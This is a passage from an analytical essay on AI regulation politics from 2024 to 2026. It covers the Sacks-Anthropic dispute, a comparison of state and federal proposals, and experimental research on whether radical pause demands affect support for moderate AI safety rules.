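A dispute in October 2025 was a good test of the campaigners' claim that opponents will attack any rule. Anthropic had endorsed California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and opposed the moratorium on state laws, but it was not calling for a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming and the need for companies to be more open about them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit a company and burden its rivals. He also blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

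Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic would prefer a national standard, and that the California law's main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This was a strong answer to the claim about start-ups, but it did not address other things Sacks may have held against the company, such as its hiring of former Biden officials and its part in opposing a moratorium the White House wanted.

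The exchange doesn't isolate the effect of a mild demand, because Sacks was reacting to Clark's fear as well as to the law. A comparison with September 2026, eleven months later, helps a little. By then Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, a far larger request than published safety plans, yet Sacks made much the same complaint about regulatory capture.

If Sacks believed in 2025 that safety plans were a first step towards a slowdown, a sympathetic reader could say that Amodei's later essays proved him right, and that the prospect of a pause had made him oppose a rule he might otherwise have accepted. His reported fear that voluntary tests would turn into licences fits this reading. But requiring a licence is not the same as halting development, and investors feared licences for other reasons.

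Other proposals from 2024 to 2026 can be compared in the same way.

| Proposal | What it would have required | Main opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safeguards, audits and liability for catastrophes | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors, some senior Democrats | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's transparency act, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Federal officials who opposed state AI laws | Newsom signed it |
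| Utah's bill, 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports | The White House | Died in the state senate |
| Federal testing order, 2026 | Voluntary tests before release | Sacks and other technology allies of Trump | Trump postponed it, then signed a voluntary version |
| Amodei's proposals, 2026 | Outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development | Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang | A voluntary accord on audits, but no law |

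The White House fought Utah's bill although it closely resembled California's act, and Sacks and his allies fought even voluntary tests. The size of the demand seems to have mattered little to the people around Trump.

A bill's mildness mattered more to Gavin Newsom. After vetoing SB 1047, he signed a milder law from the same senator. He did so in the month that Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, so the loudest call yet for a halt did not stop him. Other things had changed since the veto, including the Senate's rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws. Still, the new law left out the liability that had united companies, academics and members of Congress against SB 1047, and together they opposed it less strongly.

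### What the experiments found

Scholars of social movements have tried to measure whether an extreme group helps or harms moderate groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In one, participants read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over fifteen years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its members were described as either marching peacefully or damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The other experiment used the same design for animal rights.

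Violent tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment and, on a different scale, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The first group's extreme goal had no such effect. Support for the moderate climate group was about 71 whether the first group wanted to end fossil fuels in one year or fifteen.

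PauseAI has an extreme goal and moderate tactics. It writes letters, holds small demonstrations and forbids its members to break the law. Going by these results, its existence should have almost no effect on public support for a transparency law. That counts against both Leicht's fear of guilt by association and Elmore's hope that bold demands make modest ones look reasonable. The extreme groups did lose support themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its goal was to end all use of animals for food.

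The experiments kept the two groups separate, but in the AI debate they have not been kept separate. Simpson and colleagues warned that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the groups were really one, and opponents of AI regulation have tried to do this since 2023. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast between them more likely. Voters might instead hear about a protest and a bill months apart.

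Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular. But according to Social Change Lab research reported by Transformer, it made home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* followed two German groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the more disruptive Last Generation, through 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. When coverage of Last Generation's protests rose, support for Fridays for Future briefly rose in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments at right-leaning ones. None of these changes appeared over longer periods.

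The German pattern is a warning for American campaigners, who need Republican votes, but it concerns roadblocks and similar protests, which AI campaigners have mostly avoided. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* describes an "activist's dilemma", in which disruption makes a cause more visible but puts off possible allies, and notes that several countries tightened their protest laws in response to climate activism. Elmore has said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting, so her movement has mostly been too small to notice.

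### What people do after a warning about AI

Two studies tested messages about AI directly. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They showed some participants a statement by an invented politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the effects of AI and automation on the economy, while a control group saw no statement. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions.

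Without any statement, 64 percent wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. That share fell by about 3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.5 after the balanced one, but did not change significantly after the pessimistic one. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is therefore true of politicians' optimistic and balanced statements but not of their pessimistic ones.

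The gloomy statement did not drive people towards the petition in favour of AI, as it should have if it had provoked a public backlash. Among people who began as optimists, it raised concern about job losses. But the milder, balanced petition was the most popular. Only about 3 percent of participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org, and 52 percent of those chose the balanced one, against 36 percent for the pessimistic one. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their views on policy.

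The study has not been peer reviewed, and the statements were about jobs and wages, with no mention of extinction or a halt. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages closer to the campaigners' own. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six topics.

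A ranking like this can't show that any message would do harm, because someone may choose a warning about jobs over one about extinction and still find both persuasive, and the study had no comparison group that saw no message. The organisations behind it also campaign and advise on how to communicate about AI, and were arguing for a change of message. Their search data may be more useful. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If the letter barely led the public to look up regulation, it is unlikely to have turned them against regulation.

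None of these experiments showed participants a demand for a pause. A direct test would show four groups the same transparency bill. The first group would see only the bill. The second would also see a call for a halt from a separate organisation, the third a call for a halt from the bill's sponsor, and the fourth an opponent's claim that the sponsor secretly wanted a halt. Comparing support for the bill across the groups would show whether the demand itself reduced support or only its connection with the bill did. The test would be worth repeating with legislators' staff, since they write the laws.

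Lobbyists and officials may not react as the public does. Simpson and colleagues explain their result by saying that people who know little about a movement judge one group against another. Lobbyists know what a reporting rule would cost their clients, and that cost is the same whether or not PauseAI is protesting. Officials know the sponsors and, according to Leicht, look up who pays them. Unlike survey participants, officials can also use an extreme demand to influence how others see a bill. A governor can cite it to present his own bill as the sensible middle, while an adviser can cite it to present the same bill as the beginning of a ban.

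Public opinion also had less influence on AI policy in 2023 than it did later. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when voters pay little attention to an issue, institutions and well-connected people mostly decide it. So even if the pause letter had changed public opinion by several points in either direction, few politicians would have had reason to notice.

Milder demands would probably have met less opposition from people like Newsom, who wanted some regulation and needed a version he could defend. They would have met about as much from Sacks and the investors, who attacked published safety plans and voluntary tests in much the same terms as a slowdown. The calls for a pause gave these opponents a convenient label for proposals they already disliked. Without that label, they would still have had reason to fight the licences, liability and state laws they were mostly trying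 to prevent.
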